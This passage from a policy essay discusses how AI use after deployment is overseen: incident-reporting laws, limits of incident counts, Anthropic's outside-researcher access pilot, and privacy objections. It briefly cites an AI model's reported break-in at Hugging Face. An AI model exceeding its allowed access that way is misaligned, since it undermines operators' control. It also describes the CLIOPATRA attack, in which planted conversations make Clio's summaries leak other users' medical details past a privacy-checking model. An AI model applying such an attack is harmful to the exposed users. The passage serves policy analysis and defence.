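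California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, and protects whistleblowers (Moses, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, 2026). New York and Illinois have also passed laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). *Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for later policy. The law lets companies design their own risk management and gives government bodies the power to check their claims. Singer and colleagues add that California will need to ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

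Incident reports can reveal harms that happen outside a conversation, but they leave out the tasks that caused no harm. Ten reports of deleted databases could mean a harm rate of one in a thousand or one in a million, depending on whether there were 10,000 live-system tasks or 10 million. If reports doubled in a year, the cause could be a riskier task mix, a worse model, more users or better reporting. A regulator could tell these causes apart only if developers also reported how many tasks of each kind they handled.

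Incident reports may also miss important cases. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the Act required OpenAI to report its model's break-in at Hugging Face but may not cover similar incidents in future. Rules that require reports only for severe harm tend to leave out near misses, which are more common and could reveal a shift in the tasks users bring sooner.

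California may go further. On 18 November, the state published recommendations for mandatory safety standards, more incident reporting, and independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment (Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026)). These are still proposals. Under existing state law, audits are voluntary, and a compulsory register of AI auditors will not start until 2029. Verification after launch could include checking a developer's forecast against its usage records, if the state asked for that.

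### Outside access and the objections to it

In 2026, Anthropic let three outside groups, at Stanford, Oxford and METR, design their own studies of its usage data. Each received totals and group summaries from about 250,000 conversations in April and May, but not the conversations. Anthropic could review the results for privacy, confidential information, accuracy and details that might help people break its rules, but the researchers were otherwise free to publish findings that embarrassed the company.

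The Stanford group found that people delegated consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo, in over half of the conversations. This is evidence against the reassuring view that people keep hazardous work to themselves, but "consequential" covers far more than "hazardous", and much of the work involved legal or financial guidance that a person could check before using. In addition, a model made the judgements, and nobody could compare them with the original conversations. Anthropic found that some questions that had worked on WildChat, the public collection of chats, produced misleading categories when the researchers applied them to Claude's users.

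The pilot was also slow. The partnerships began in February and Anthropic published the first results in August. Outside access at that pace can improve later forecasts but can't stop a launch that is going badly. Anthropic chose partners it already knew, and its staff made the final decision about which data to share. The pilot left out business and API customers, so the studies could not have detected a rise in risky work by most companies' agents.

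*Post-Deployment Observability as a Foundation for Well-Being-Aligned Human–AI Co-Evolution* (Skumanich and Kim, 2026) proposes monitoring AI without access to company logs. Observers would look for signs such as sudden jumps in the volume of AI output, or similar text appearing on several platforms. This could reveal a spam campaign that uses several developers' models, which no single developer could see in full. This monitoring would not help much with accidents inside a company's systems. The proposal is a conceptual framework that Skumanich and Kim have not tested.

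Privacy is the main objection to wider access. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) showed that an attacker could plant conversations in a local copy of Clio to make its summaries reveal information from someone else's chat. In tests with synthetic medical conversations, an attacker who knew a person's age, gender and one symptom could extract their medical history in up to 65% of cases. The attack defeated several layers of protection, including the model that checks summaries for private information.

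Anthropic replies that such an attack would be very difficult in practice. It publishes the dates of a sample only after the study, the planted conversations would have to be selected at random from a huge number, and staff review every summary. Privacy specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the pilot's data and failed. Annamalai and colleagues answer that outside access gives more people advance knowledge of a study, and that an audit should assume a stronger attacker. They want formal guarantees, which set a mathematical limit on how much the results can reveal about any one person.

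Formal privacy guarantees are hard to apply to written summaries, as Tamkin and colleagues point out, but correcting the task mix requires only counts. A developer could add a little random noise to the number of tasks of each kind before publishing it. If the noise typically changed a count by about 14, then 20,000 live-system tasks in a sample of 250,000 would still read as 8.0%, but a count of 5 would become meaningless. Anthropic's plan to raise its minimum group sizes substantially would also protect users better but hide more of the rare uses. Confidential reports to a regulator are a better channel for data on rare uses.

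Developers also have a commercial reason to keep usage data secret. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that publishing it could reveal information about a company's users to competitors, even when publication would serve the public. A developer could avoid most of this risk by publishing only how the share of each kind of task in real use compares with its share in the tests. In the three-task example, it would report that live-system tasks were four times as common in real use as in testing, without revealing how many customers it has or what they do. Outsiders would have to trust that figure unless an independent verifier had checked it against the records.
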